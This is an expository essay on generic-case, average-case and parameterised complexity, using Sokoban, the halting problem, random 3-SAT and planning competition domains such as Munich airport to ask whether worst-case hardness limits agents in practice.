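*Generic-case complexity* measures how hard a problem is when we ignore a set of inputs whose share tends to zero as the inputs grow. It came out of group theory, a branch of algebra where most of the standard computational problems have no algorithm that solves every instance. According to Gilman and colleagues, people working on the Magnus software package in the 1990s noticed that simple strategies still did well on some of these problems. A problem is *generically* solvable in polynomial time if some algorithm never gives a wrong answer and finishes in polynomial time on a share of inputs that tends to 1. The algorithm may run forever on the rest.

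By this standard, some notorious problems are easy for trivial reasons. In the Post correspondence problem, each input is a list of pairs of words. The question is whether some sequence of pairs from the list, with repeats allowed, spells the same text when you join the first words as when you join the second words. No algorithm answers this for every list. But any solution must start with a pair in which one word is the beginning of the other. Gilman and colleagues therefore use an algorithm that answers "no" if the list has no such pair, and otherwise gives up. For lists of 20 pairs, with words of up to 20 letters from a two-letter alphabet, it gives up on at most about one list in 2,500. This share falls exponentially as the lists and words grow.

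Their algorithm for 3-SAT, the satisfiability problem for formulas whose clauses each have three variables, is just as crude. It looks for the eight clauses that together rule out every setting of the first three variables. If it finds all eight, the formula is unsatisfiable. In Gilman and colleagues' notation, nearly every sufficiently long formula contains them.

Sokoban is easy in the same way. Suppose a program fills a 100-by-100 board by making each square, with equal probability, a wall, floor, empty storage, a box on floor or a box on storage. It then places the keeper, and keeps the board only if it has as many boxes as storage squares. A typical board has about 260 boxes stuck off storage in a corner between two walls, so the puzzle can't be solved. Fewer than one board in a million has no such box. An algorithm that only looks for these boxes can therefore correctly answer "no"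 on nearly every board, and the exceptions become exponentially rarer as boards grow.

So if the usual conjectures hold, every efficient algorithm fails on exponentially many Sokoban levels, but a trivial one succeeds on all but a vanishing share. In this sense, people who say hard instances are rare are right about Sokoban, but the reason is that most levels are unsolvable jumbles that no puzzle designer would publish and few tasks would resemble.

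### The halting problem on almost all programs

The most extreme example is the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm solves it for every program. But Hamkins and Miasnikov gave a fast algorithm that solves it for almost all programs for one common type of Turing machine (*The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, 2013; the proof first appeared in 2006).

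In this type of Turing machine, the tape is infinite to the right but has a left end, where the head starts. If the head moves off that end, the computation breaks off, and Hamkins and Miasnikov count this as not halting.

Half of all programs with n states move left at the first step and crash at once. The others move right and enter a state that is almost certainly new if n is large. The instruction for a new state is as likely to move the head left as right, so the head follows a random walk until a state repeats. A theorem of Pólya's implies that such a walk eventually passes the left end with probability 1. The algorithm runs a program for at most n steps and gives an answer if the program halts or crashes before repeating a state. The share of programs that do so tends to 1 as n grows, and nearly all of them crash.

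The share of programs the method answers approaches 1 slowly. A program with 10,000 states typically repeats a state after about a hundred steps. About 8% of random walks are still on the tape by then, so the method leaves roughly one such program in twelve unanswered. Myasnikov and Rybalov proved in *Generic complexity of undecidable problems* (2008) that no algorithm can make the share of unanswered programs shrink exponentially fast. Their proof pads programs with states they never reach. This produces many larger programs with the same behaviour, so every hard program has many hard copies.

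### Why the encoding matters

Hamkins and Miasnikov's proof depends on the tape having a left end that the head can fall off. They left open the case of a tape that is infinite in both directions, and admitted that this was unsatisfactory, since the two types of machine can compute exactly the same things. Rybalov (2017), in *On the Generic Undecidability of the Halting Problem for Normalized Turing Machines*, showed that a small restriction on programs reverses the result: instructions near the start may not mention high-numbered states. Every Turing machine has an equivalent of this form, but no algorithm can decide halting on almost all such programs, whichever type of tape they use.

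A language designer can choose whether hard instances are rare. *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem* (Valmari, 2013) describes SpaciousC++, an imaginary version of C++. A program in it runs as usual if the first half of its text is spaces, and otherwise halts immediately. Programmers could write anything in SpaciousC++ that they can write in C++, but a halting tester that only checks for the spaces would be right about almost every program. Valmari calls this an "anomaly stealing the result", because the theorem is true for a reason unrelated to the difficulty of the programs people care about. He considers the result for one-way tapes another example.

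More compact languages lead to the opposite conclusion. SpaciousC++ can double the length of a program, so real programs make up a vanishing share of its texts. *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited* (Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen, 2015) studies languages into which a translator can convert programs from any other language, adding at most a fixed number of bits. In such a language, every algorithm for the halting problem errs on a share of programs that stays above some positive constant. *Generically undecidable and hard problems* (2024) describes a related technique called cloning, which replaces each input with a large set of equivalent ones so that hard inputs no longer form a negligible share.

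The share of hard Sokoban levels is just as sensitive to what is counted. A rule that excluded every level with a box stuck in a corner would remove most of the easy levels without making any other level harder. Designers could also describe levels in a notation that leaves out sealed-off areas, which would merge 3^1,800 versions of a level into one. Neither change would affect an agent that has to clear a particular warehouse.

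### What counting leaves open

The inputs that come up in a task are not an even sample of all the strings of a given length. The simplex algorithm, a standard method for problems such as allocating limited resources at the lowest cost, takes exponential time on inputs that Klee and Minty constructed. But Gilman and colleagues report that people use it hundreds of times a day and that it almost always works quickly.

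Satisfiability solvers can fail often on one collection of formulas and still succeed on the formulas that engineers produce. The 3-SAT algorithm that looks for eight clauses solves almost all long formulas when each formula counts equally. But Hemaspaandra and Williams explain that modern solvers need exponential time on random formulas when the generator keeps the number of clauses in a fixed proportion to the number of variables. The same solvers handle many large formulas from industry, including some that engineers used to check parts of Intel's Core i7 processor.

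A task can also consist mostly of the rare hard instances. In the padded problem, only one in 2^9,900 strings of 10,000 bits has the right ending. But nobody has a reason to ask about the others, so anyone using this notation would write one of the rare strings every time.

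## Which inputs count as typical

Both sides of the debate appeal to typical inputs. Critics of the argument say that hard instances are untypical, and its defenders say that everyday schedules and errands are already hard. They use the word in at least four senses:

- *Uniformly random*: every input of a given size is equally likely.
- *Random at a chosen density*: a program draws inputs at random but keeps some ratio fixed, such as the share of walls on a board.
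- *Slightly perturbed*: somebody picks any input at all, and chance then changes it a little.
- *Produced by a real task*: the inputs are the ones that an actual warehouse, airline or chip maker has to deal with.

The premise that agents meet hard instances is about real tasks, but most of the theorems use the other three senses of "typical" because mathematicians need a distribution they can write down.

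### Random boards

A Sokoban board with an equal mix of walls, floor, storage and boxes is almost always unsolvable, and thinning out the walls and boxes doesn't help much. Suppose a program fills a 60-by-60 board with 30% walls and 5% boxes, or 180 boxes, and scatters storage squares for them. Each box has a 0.3 probability of having a wall directly above it and the same probability of having one directly to its left, so about 9% of them, or 16 boxes, should have both and therefore never be able to move.

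The other three kinds of corner also trap a box, so a box is stuck if it has a wall above or below it and another to its left or right. This happens with probability (1 − 0.7²)², or about 0.26. That makes about 47 stuck boxes, few of which start on storage, so the level is obviously unsolvable. To bring the expected number of stuck boxes below one, the program would have to cut the walls to less than 4% of the board. Real warehouses are not like this, because people don't store dozens of boxes where nobody can move them.

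Uniformly random formulas are easy in a similar way. With 100 variables, there are 1,293,600 possible clauses of three different variables. A program that includes each one with probability one half produces a formula with nearly 6,500 clauses per variable. About 630 triples of variables will have all eight clauses that Gilman and colleagues' algorithm looks for, and one such triple is enough to show that the formula is unsatisfiable.

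### Random instances near a threshold

In *Where the Really Hard Problems Are* (1991), Peter Cheeseman, Bob Kanefsky and William Taylor looked for harder random instances. One of their examples was graph colouring, in which linked points must have different colours. A colouring is easy to find when there are few links, and a search soon runs into a contradiction when there are many. In between, the chance that a colouring exists drops abruptly from near 1 to near 0, and the hardest instances are around that drop. They attributed the difficulty to the many near-solutions there, which break only a few constraints but are far from any real solution. They called the drop a *phase transition*, by analogy with the freezing of water.

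The best-studied example is random 3-SAT. For each clause, a generator picks three variables and negates each with probability 1/2. One clause rules out an eighth of all assignments, so a formula with n variables and m clauses has on average 2^n × (7/8)^m solutions. Above about 5.19 clauses per variable, this average shrinks towards zero as n grows, and nearly every formula is unsatisfiable. The true threshold for unsatisfiability is lower, because below 5.19 a few formulas with huge numbers of solutions can keep the average high even when most formulas have none.

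Physicists' methods predict a threshold near 4.267 clauses per variable. Vorobyev (2026), in *An upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability threshold*, proved that nearly all large formulas with a ratio of 4.268 are unsatisfiable. Proofs that solutions usually exist cover only ratios up to 3.52. Until 2026, nobody had shown that the threshold for 3-SAT settles at a fixed value as formulas grow. Gamarnik (2026), in *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas*, reports that Carenini, and shortly afterwards an OpenAI model, proved this for clauses of every fixed length.

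Search becomes slow before the number of clauses per variable reaches the threshold where solutions disappear. In *Approximate analysis of search algorithms with "physical" methods*, Cocco, Monasson and colleagues analysed a standard backtracking search, which sets one variable at a time, works out the consequences and undoes its last choice when it meets a contradiction. With one common rule for choosing variables, the search time grows in proportion to n up to about 3.0 clauses per variable and exponentially above that.

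Formulas with a ratio between 3.0 and the threshold nearly all have solutions, so the difficulty comes from the search. Each choice shortens some clauses, and shorter clauses are harder to satisfy. After enough choices, the remaining formula typically has no solution, even though the original had one. The program must then prove that the remaining formula has no solution before it can undo the early choice that caused the problem. Other simple algorithms avoid this up to a ratio of 3.52.

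### Hard for one method

Above the threshold, a backtracking program has to show that no solution exists. Its record of failed attempts amounts to a proof in *resolution*, a system whose only rule infers "A or B" from "A or x" and "B or not x". The proof is complete when it reaches an empty clause. In *Many Hard Examples for Resolution* (1988), Václav Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved that at a fixed ratio above the threshold, nearly all random formulas need resolution proofs of exponential length. Their result does not depend on P ≠ NP or any other conjecture. Raising the ratio shortens the proofs, so search times fall again beyond the threshold but stay exponential in n.

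This theorem limits one style of reasoning, and other styles can do better. As a test, Cocco and colleagues used XORSAT, a variant of satisfiability in which a clause is true when an odd number of its parts are true. Search methods that take exponential time on random SAT also take exponential time on random XORSAT. But each clause is a linear equation in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, so a program can solve the whole system quickly by the elimination method taught in school algebra. XORSAT has a sharp threshold even though it is in P, which counts against the hope of Cheeseman and colleagues that phase transitions might help to tell hard problems from easy ones.

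Even 3-SAT turned out to be easier than most theorists thought. In October 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that an algorithm solves every 3-SAT formula in *subexponential* time, meaning the number of steps eventually falls below c^n for every c greater than 1. According to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*, the algorithm counts a formula's satisfying assignments exactly, using only polynomial memory. It cannot be a form of resolution, because resolution needs exponentially long proofs on random formulas.

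The result refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so that hypothesis can no longer be used to claim that hard problems take exponential time. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* reports that Anthropic announced a refutation on the same day. It also quotes Ryan Williams of MIT, who had publicly doubted the hypothesis and felt vindicated. The result does not affect P ≠ NP, since a subexponential algorithm can still be far slower than any polynomial one.

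### Phase transitions in Sokoban

Sokoban also has a phase transition in solvability, at least on small boards. In *Phase Transitions in the Solvability of Sokoban*, Hänger (2013) ran a general-purpose planning program on 1,000 random levels at each wall density. Each level was 10 by 10 with four boxes, none placed on the outer edge, where most would be stuck. Half of the levels were solvable at 17.2% walls and almost none at 35%. The average search time peaked at 20% walls, close to where solvability fell most steeply.

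The pattern is less clear than in 3-SAT because search times were also high on boards without walls, where nearly every level was solvable. The averages exclude searches that did not finish within the time limit of up to 30 minutes, so they omit the hardest levels.

Stuck boxes probably explain much of the drop. At 17.2% walls, each box has about a 10% chance of starting in a corner between two walls, so about a third of boards with four boxes have at least one box stuck this way. Since half of the boards are unsolvable, roughly two thirds of the unsolvable boards can be recognized at a glance.

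If the proportions of walls and boxes stay fixed as the board grows, the number of stuck boxes grows with the board's area, and the chance of a solution falls towards zero. Hänger observed the start of this decline. He combined walls and boxes into a single density measure and set it so that about half of the 10-by-10 boards were solvable. At the same density, fewer than half of the larger boards were solvable. Random Sokoban at fixed densities therefore has no threshold that persists as the board grows, like the one in 3-SAT. Researchers who want large, hard random levels have to thin out the walls as the board grows or design the levels another way.

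Choosing a density can thus produce hard instances without anyone arranging boxes to simulate a computer. But this doesn't show that the tasks an agent faces have that density. A firm with too few trucks for its deliveries may be close to the threshold, while one with trucks to spare may be far from it.

### Inputs with small random errors

Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced *smoothed analysis* in 2001 to explain why the simplex method is fast in practice despite its exponential worst case. Their approach is a compromise between the worst case and the average:

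1. An opponent chooses any input x, scaled to a standard size.
2. Chance adds an independent error to each number in x, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
3. The analyst averages the running time over the errors.

The smoothed running time is the largest average running time an opponent can force by choosing an input x, to which random noise is then added. It equals max over x of E[T(x + σg)], where T is the running time, g is the random noise and σ sets the noise's size. When σ = 0, this is the worst-case running time. When σ is very large, the noise outweighs the opponent's choice and the measure is close to an ordinary average.

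Spielman and Teng proved that one version of the simplex method has a smoothed running time, meaning the worst expected time after small random noise is added to the input, that is polynomial in the problem size and 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Slow inputs are therefore isolated, and an opponent who can't control the last few digits of the numbers can't reliably choose one. This is a good reason to expect easy inputs when the numbers are measured prices or distances.

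René Beier and Berthold Vöcking extended the idea to discrete problems in *Typical Properties of Winners and Losers in Discrete Optimization* (2004). They considered problems in which an agent selects items from a list to get the best total, and random noise is added to the items' numbers. Such a problem has polynomial smoothed complexity exactly when it has a randomised *pseudo-polynomial* algorithm, meaning one that is fast when the numbers are small.

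Packing a bag with a weight limit is such a problem. Suppose there are 100 items, each with a value drawn uniformly at random from an interval of width 0.01. For any one item, the probability that the best selection including it and the best selection without it have totals within a millionth of each other is at most 0.0002, because this happens only if the item's own value falls in a tiny range. Over all 100 items, the probability is at most 2%. So at least 98% of the time, the best selection's total exceeds the second-best's by more than a millionth, and rounding every value to eight decimal places doesn't change which selection is best. The rounded numbers are short enough for the pseudo-polynomial method, whatever digits the opponent chose.

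The travelling salesman problem remains hard when its distances are perturbed slightly. It is NP-hard even when every distance is 1 or 2 and the question is whether some tour uses only distances of 1. With 100 cities, changing each distance by less than 0.005 changes the length of a tour by less than half a unit, so the shortest tour on the perturbed map still answers the original question. An algorithm that could solve the perturbed maps could therefore solve all the original ones.

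Sokoban is harder still to smooth. If each push has a cost, small errors in the costs don't affect whether a solution exists, but errors in the layout would. Changing 1% of the squares on a 60-by-60 board means 36 changes, probably enough to break the devices in a level like Culberson's. But the changed level would often be unsolvable, or solvable by an unintended route, and an agent sent to clear a particular warehouse has to work with its actual layout.

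### Levin's definition of easy on average

Cocco and colleagues plot the median time for 10,000 random formulas and note that a few exceptionally hard ones may push the average above it. A good definition of "easy on average" therefore has to specify how much such exceptions count.

If "efficient on typical inputs" is defined as having a polynomial average running time, the same algorithm can qualify on one machine and not on another. Suppose an algorithm takes n² steps on almost every input of size n, but 2^n steps on one input in 2^n. Its average is about n² + 1, which is polynomial. On a simpler kind of machine that needs t² steps to do what the first does in t, the rare input takes 4^n steps and adds 4^n/2^n = 2^n to the average, which is no longer polynomial. Elsewhere in complexity theory the two machines count as equally good, because squaring a polynomial gives another polynomial.

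Leonid Levin's 1986 definition avoids this by shrinking the running times before averaging them. An algorithm runs in polynomial time on average if, for some fixed ε > 0, the average of T(x)^ε grows at most linearly with n. In the example, ε = 1/2 works on the first machine, since the average of √T is about n, and ε = 1/4 gives the same result on the slower machine. Hemaspaandra and Williams connect Levin's definition with a similar aim, that harmless changes, such as translating one problem into another, should not affect the classification.

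Under this definition, the share of inputs that need more than t steps is at most Cn/t^ε, for some constant C. With ε = 1/2, giving the algorithm a hundred times as many steps lowers this limit by a factor of ten.

Levin made the input distribution part of the problem, so satisfiability under two different distributions counts as two different *distributional problems*, and one may be easy while the other is hard. Under one special distribution, the universal distribution, the average case is as bad as the worst. Theorists usually consider *samplable* distributions, from which an efficient program can draw instances. This class is broad because it covers any task whose instances come from a process that a computer could simulate efficiently.

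### Heuristica

Even if some instances are hard, it doesn't follow that anyone can find them. Russell Impagliazzo's *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (1995) describes five worlds that are consistent with what theorists have proved. *Impagliazzo's Worlds Through the Lens of Conditional Kolmogorov Complexity* defines them roughly as follows:

- In *Algorithmica*, NP is easy even in the worst case.
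- In *Heuristica*, NP is hard in the worst case but easy on average.
- In *Pessiland*, NP is hard on average, but there are no one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse.
- In *Minicrypt*, one-way functions exist but public-key cryptography does not.
- In *Cryptomania*, public-key cryptography exists.

The argument about agents fails most clearly in Heuristica, a hypothetical world where no efficient algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem, just as the second premise requires. But for any efficient process that produces instances of a problem in NP, some algorithm would solve them in polynomial time on average. Finding a hard instance would take about as long as solving it.

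To rule out Heuristica, a theorist would have to show that if NP is easy on average, it is also easy in the worst case. A full proof would have to turn every Sokoban level into random samples from a single distribution. Hiding a level on a larger board doesn't achieve this, because it produces a random disguise of that level, and each level has a different pool of disguises. The survey *Average-Case Complexity* describes a result of Feigenbaum and Fortnow that makes such a proof unlikely. Under standard assumptions, the method cannot work for NP if the program chooses all its samples in advance and each one follows the target distribution.

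Many familiar proof methods also can't exclude Heuristica, because they would still work if all programs could consult the same extra source of answers, called an *oracle*. Impagliazzo's *Relativized Separations of Worst-Case and Average-Case Complexities for NP* constructs an oracle that makes NP easy on average but leaves it hard in the worst case.

The main progress came from Hirahara's 2021 paper *Average-Case Hardness of NP from Exponential Worst-Case Hardness Assumptions*, which proves a theorem about the polynomial hierarchy, the series of classes built on top of NP. If every problem in the hierarchy is easy on average, then each has a worst-case algorithm that takes 2^(O(n/log n)) steps. For 1,000-bit inputs, ignoring constants, that is around 2^100 steps instead of 2^1,000. The theorem rules out a version of Heuristica in which the worst case in the hierarchy is fully exponential,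 but not one in which it is merely slower than every polynomial.

Nobody had closed that gap by October 2026, when Goldberg, Hu and colleagues showed in *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* that closing it for the hierarchy is equivalent to turning any efficient algorithm for one question about compressing data into an efficient algorithm for a harder one. In both questions, a program must distinguish strings that a short program can print in t steps from strings that no similarly short program can print even in a longer time. The longer time is much longer than t in the easier question, such as t² steps, but only t plus a polynomial in the length of the string in the harder one. Goldberg and colleagues proved that methods unaffected by oracles cannot achieve this conversion either. Excluding Heuristica for NP itself would be at least as difficult, because it would also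 exclude the version for the hierarchy.

Most theorists nevertheless believe that we live in Cryptomania, because the ciphers in use seem secure. A secure cipher needs instances that are hard on average and easy to produce, so its existence would rule out Heuristica. But no one has proved that one exists. *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2026) points out that Pessiland also remains possible. Nobody can yet derive the third premise from the second, even for artificial distributions.

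### Inputs that come from tasks

Ruling out Heuristica would not settle whether hardness results limit agents. In *Rethinking Heuristica* (Computational Complexity, 2024), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow argued that the definition of Heuristica does not capture real-world problems, despite the name. Computers now solve many of the NP problems that come up in practice, and cryptography still works. We therefore seem to live in both Heuristica and Cryptomania, which is impossible by definition.

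The contradiction disappears once we specify which distributions count. In Heuristica, NP must be easy under every samplable distribution, including those cryptographers choose to make it hard. An airline only needs the distribution of its own schedules to be easy. Fortnow suggested that theorists might need a new world, perhaps called "Practica". Researchers who build satisfiability solvers had told him that the hard problems are the ones people design to be hard, but he saw no obvious way to turn that into a mathematical definition.

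Settling whether P equals NP would not establish how hard an agent's next task is. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow says he expects P ≠ NP to be true, but that it could coexist with solvers and neural networks that work well on the problems people care about. P could also equal NP through an algorithm too slow for anyone to use.

The record of practical success, such as the large industrial formulas that solvers handle, is more direct evidence, but people partly choose which instances enter it. One reader of Fortnow's 2024 post pointed out that small, easily recognised formulas can defeat every solver, and that programmers ignore them because they don't occur in industry. Engineers also avoid writing their problems in forms they know a solver handles badly. Another reader added that solvers often fail in practice and that people rarely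 publish the failures.

This selection can weaken or strengthen the case that hardness results limit a general agent. An agent that can choose how to formulate its tasks benefits from the same habits as the engineers, and may meet even fewer hard instances than a random sample of the world's problems would suggest. If it has to take each problem as it comes, it may meet more of them than the published successes suggest. Researchers would need a record of every task the agent received to measure how often that happens, including tasks that people had previously dropped because no program could solve them.

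## What makes realistic planning problems easier

Since 1998, planning researchers have tested their programs on public collections of tasks, and theorists have worked out how hard many of those tasks are in the worst case. We can therefore compare these worst-case results with how well the programs performed.

Bylander proved that STRIPS planning is PSPACE-complete in general and found few restrictions on the actions that make it easy. Planning stays PSPACE-complete even if no action has more than two preconditions and two effects. Bylander considered this discouraging for domain-independent planning, the attempt to write one program that accepts any task in the language. Yet by the early 2000s such programs were finding plans for sizable tasks. Planning in the language was still as hard in the worst case, so much of the explanation must lie in the tasks.

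### Some plan or the best plan

A planning *domain* is a family of tasks with the same kinds of objects and actions, such as all delivery jobs that use trucks and aeroplanes. The International Planning Competition has built up a standard collection of domains. *New Complexity Results for Classical Planning Benchmarks* (Helmert, 2006) works out the worst-case complexity of the domains from the first four competitions, and Helmert's doctoral thesis, *Solving Planning Tasks in Theory and Practice* (2006), does so at greater length.

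| Domain | Task | Finding some plan | Finding a shortest plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics | Deliver packages by truck and plane | Polynomial | NP-hard |
| Depots | Move crates by truck and stack them | Polynomial | NP-hard |
| Driverlog | Deliver packages in trucks that need drivers | Polynomial | NP-hard |
| Rovers | Collect data on a planet | Polynomial | NP-hard |
| Satellite | Take images from orbit | Polynomial | NP-hard |
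| Zenotravel | Fly passengers between cities | Polynomial | NP-hard |
| FreeCell | Solve a solitaire card game | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Airport | Direct planes on the ground | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

In the first six domains, a program can find a plan by achieving one goal at a time. In Driverlog, for example, a driver can walk to a truck, drive to a package, deliver it, and then do the same for the next package. Each trip is only a shortest-path problem, and no delivery makes a later one impossible.

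The resulting plan may be very wasteful. A good plan combines trips, and choosing the best order is NP-hard even in Logistics with a single vehicle. Helmert showed that in Logistics, Depots, Satellite and Zenotravel, a polynomial algorithm can guarantee a plan at most a fixed number of times longer than the shortest. In Driverlog and Rovers, no polynomial algorithm can guarantee this for any fixed number, unless P = NP. In Driverlog, one long walk by a driver can make several deliveries possible, and choosing the fewest such walks is as hard as covering a set of items with as few groups as possible, which is NP-hard.

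The argument therefore depends heavily on its fourth premise, that an agent must solve instances exactly as posed. Finding the shortest plan is NP-hard in all eight of these domains, but finding any working plan takes only polynomial time in six of them.

But an agent can accept a wasteful plan only if it has the resources to carry it out. Helmert also studied delivery domains in which vehicles have limited fuel, and found that none has a polynomial algorithm for finding even one plan, unless P = NP. Limited fuel restricts the number of trips, so any plan that works has to be economical. A delivery job that is easy to plan when a firm has fuel to spare can therefore become hard when fuel is scarce.

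The classes in the table are a poor guide to which tasks are difficult for planners in practice. Helmert ran a planner called Fast Downward on 550 tasks from the first three competitions, in six configurations with five minutes each. Together, the configurations solved all but ten tasks. Seven of the failures were among the 22 Depots tasks, even though a plan for these can be found in polynomial time, and only three were among the 80 FreeCell tasks. Another planner, LPG, solved every Depots task but failed on 74 of the FreeCell tasks. Helmert attributes Fast Downward's trouble with Depots partly to its having no technique for ordering goals, which matters when crates have to be stacked.

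A polynomial algorithm may also be too slow to use. Helmert proved that optimal planning takes polynomial time in Schedule, a domain about shaping and painting objects in a workshop. But for the tasks used in the competition, the proof's upper bound on running time grows with the 614,400th power of the task's size.

### Munich airport

Airport has the worst complexity in the table and is also one of the most realistic domains. Each task gives the positions of some planes on a network of taxiway segments and a destination for each plane. Two planes on the ground cannot share a segment, and safety rules forbid them to occupy certain pairs of segments at the same time.

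Helmert proved that Airport is PSPACE-complete by a reduction from a puzzle in which tokens slide around a network and may never stand next to each other. Hearn and Demaine had already shown that the puzzle is PSPACE-complete. Each token becomes a plane, and because some of the puzzles need exponentially many moves, some Airport problems do too. In a second reduction, at most one move is ever legal, so the planner has no choices to make and all the difficulty comes from the number of moves.

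The fourth competition (IPC-4), held in 2004, used 50 Airport tasks, which its organisers exported from an airport simulator called Astras. The first 20 are set at small invented airports, the next 15 on one half of Munich airport and the last 15 on the whole of it. The final task has 15 moving planes, which Hoffmann and Edelkamp (2005), in *The Deterministic Part of IPC-4*, describe as typical of real traffic there. Each planner had half an hour of computing time and one gigabyte of memory per task.

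Three planners that weren't built for airports did well on the 50 airport planning tasks. Fast Diagonally Downward, a version of Fast Downward, solved all of them, while LPG-TD and SGPlan failed on the largest.

The number of planes mattered more than the size of the airport. Tasks 26 to 35 became steadily harder as the number of planes on half of Munich airport rose from 6 to 12. Task 36 used the whole airport with only two planes, and the planners got faster again. With S segments and n planes, there are roughly S^n possible positions. Twelve planes on 100 segments have about 10^24 positions, but two planes on 200 segments have only about 40,000.

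Hoffmann and Edelkamp attribute the good results to the layout of the airports. Two planes can block each other permanently only if they need to cross the same segment in opposite directions. Most taxiways are one-way, so this can happen only in crowded parking areas. Helmert's reduction, by contrast, uses networks in which planes can travel both ways along every connection and constantly get in each other's way.

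This is good evidence against the third premise, that the instances an agent meets are among the hard ones. The domain is as hard as STRIPS planning in general, yet a general-purpose program handled realistic traffic at a major airport. But it only had to find some plan, whereas real controllers want to minimise the planes' total travel time. The organisers couldn't express that goal in the competition's language, though Hoffmann and Edelkamp admit that it is "really the only reason for using a computer to control the traffic". Planners that guaranteed the fewest actions or time steps did clearly worse than the others. Wherever one of them found an optimal plan, Fast Diagonally Downward's plan was also optimal, but for most of the larger tasks they found no plan to compare it with.

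### Short plans

Directing traffic at Munich airport doesn't require a plan with exponentially many moves. Bäckström and Jonsson (2011) measured how hard planning remains after discounting plan length in *All PSPACE-complete Planning Problems are Equal*.

Bäckström and Jonsson changed how the limit on plan length is written in a planning instance. Normally, a limit of a million steps is written as a binary number, which takes 20 digits. They write it as a row of a million 1s. The instance is then at least as long as the plan, so an efficient algorithm may take time polynomial in the length of the plan. With this change, STRIPS planning is NP-complete instead of PSPACE-complete, because a program can check a proposed plan quickly.

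Planning is still hard when plans are short, because the problem is then NP-complete. If 100 actions are available at every step, there are 10^100 possible plans of 50 steps. So short plans explain why realistic tasks are easier than the worst cases in PSPACE, but not why planners solve them in minutes.

Unlike the usual measure, the new one also reflects the difficulty of checking individual actions, which can make a task hard even when its plan is short. If checking a single action means solving an NP-complete timetabling problem, planning is still PSPACE-complete by the usual measure, but it moves up a level in the polynomial hierarchy by the new one.

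Bäckström and Jonsson also proved that, for an instance of length x, it is enough for a search to guess about x log x bits of a plan. Membership in NP guarantees only that some polynomial number of bits is enough.

Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026), in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁*, studied a planning language in which every action has one precondition and one effect. The *small-solution hypothesis* says that every solvable task in this language has a plan whose length is at most polynomial in the number of facts. If the hypothesis is true, planning in the language is NP-complete. Allowing two preconditions per action makes planning PSPACE-complete.

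A shortest plan never repeats a state, so in a task with n facts it has at most 2^n − 1 actions. Edelkamp and colleagues used a satisfiability solver to find the true maximum for small n. With five facts it is 29 actions out of a possible 31. With six it is only 39 out of 63, which took about two weeks to compute. For seven facts, they found a task that needs 50 actions but couldn't show that none needs more. They also proved that when n is at least 16, a shortest plan in most tasks of this kind visits at most three quarters of the states. That limit still grows exponentially with n, so they consider the question open.

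Even a proof of the hypothesis would cover few practical tasks directly, because even simple actions can have too many preconditions. Loading a parcel into a truck has two, since the parcel and the truck must each be at the loading place. Bäckström and Jonsson note more generally that languages known to guarantee short plans are too restricted for most applications, and that nobody had found a restriction on the language that captures the easy applications.

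### Small parameters

In *parameterised complexity*, researchers look for a number k that stays small in practice and accounts for a problem's difficulty. A problem is *fixed-parameter tractable* if some algorithm solves it in time g(k) × p(n), where n is the size of the instance, p is a polynomial and g can be any function. Even a huge instance can then be easy to solve if k is small.

Plan length is a poor choice for k. Downey, Fellows and Stege showed in 1999 that STRIPS planning is probably not fixed-parameter tractable when k is plan length. With 1,000 available actions, a simple search for a ten-step plan has 10^30 sequences to try.

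Bäckström and Jonsson found that the definition also gives absurd results. If we allow only tasks with at most 2^(2^k) actions, trying every sequence of k actions takes time that depends mainly on k. Because g may grow as fast as we like, the problem then counts as tractable. For ten-step plans, this includes tasks with 2^1024 actions. By this standard, planning is hard only when the plan is very short and the number of available actions is enormous, which is the opposite of what happens in practice.

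Nir Lipovetzky and Hector Geffner proposed a more useful parameter in *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems* (2012). Their *width* measures roughly how many facts a planner has to keep track of together. A simplified version of a delivery task from Helmert's thesis shows how it works. A car starts at A, in a town where every road leads to a hub, D. A parcel is waiting at C and has to go to E, in another town. A truck that starts at E travels between E and D. The shortest plan has nine actions:

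1. Drive the car from A to D.
2. Drive the car from D to C.
3. Load the parcel into the car.
4. Drive the car back to D.
5. Unload the parcel.
6. Drive the truck from E to D.
7. Load the parcel into the truck.
8. Drive the truck back to E.
9. Unload the parcel.

Lipovetzky and Geffner's program searches outwards from the start and discards any state that contains nothing new. In its simplest version, a state is new only if some fact is true in it for the first time. That version fails here because it discards the state where the car returns to D with the parcel, since the car has been at D before and the parcel was already in the car. The next version checks pairs of facts. No earlier state had both the car at D and the parcel in the car, so the program keeps this one and goes on to find the plan.

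A task with 1,000 facts has about half a million pairs of facts, so the second version, which looks at pairs, keeps at most about half a million states out of a possible 2^1000. Lipovetzky and Geffner split competition tasks into almost 38,000 tasks with one goal each. The simplest version solved 37% of them, and the second version solved another 51%.

These figures apply to one goal at a time. Delivering 20 parcels may require the program to keep track of 20 facts at once, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of facts in each. Lipovetzky and Geffner therefore had their planner achieve the goals one after another. That works well for deliveries but can fail when achieving one goal blocks another, as often happens in Sokoban.

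Ryan Williams, Carla Gomes and Bart Selman proposed another parameter in *Backdoors to Typical Case Complexity* (2003). A *backdoor* is a set of variables in a formula that, once set correctly, allows a solver to find values for all the rest with its fast simplification rules. One formula that encoded a logistics task had 6,783 variables and a backdoor of only 12. Twelve variables have just 4,096 possible settings, so a solver that knew which variables to use could quickly try them all.

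But the solver isn't given the 12 backdoor variables, and there are about 2 × 10^37 ways to choose 12 variables out of 6,783, far too many to test. In practice, solvers use rules of thumb that tend to pick influential variables early, and they restart when a search is going badly. Williams, Gomes and Selman looked for backdoors in formulas that solvers could already handle. Their results help explain why solvers succeed on those formulas, but an agent with a new formula can't easily tell beforehand whether the formula has a small backdoor.

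### Ignoring what actions undo

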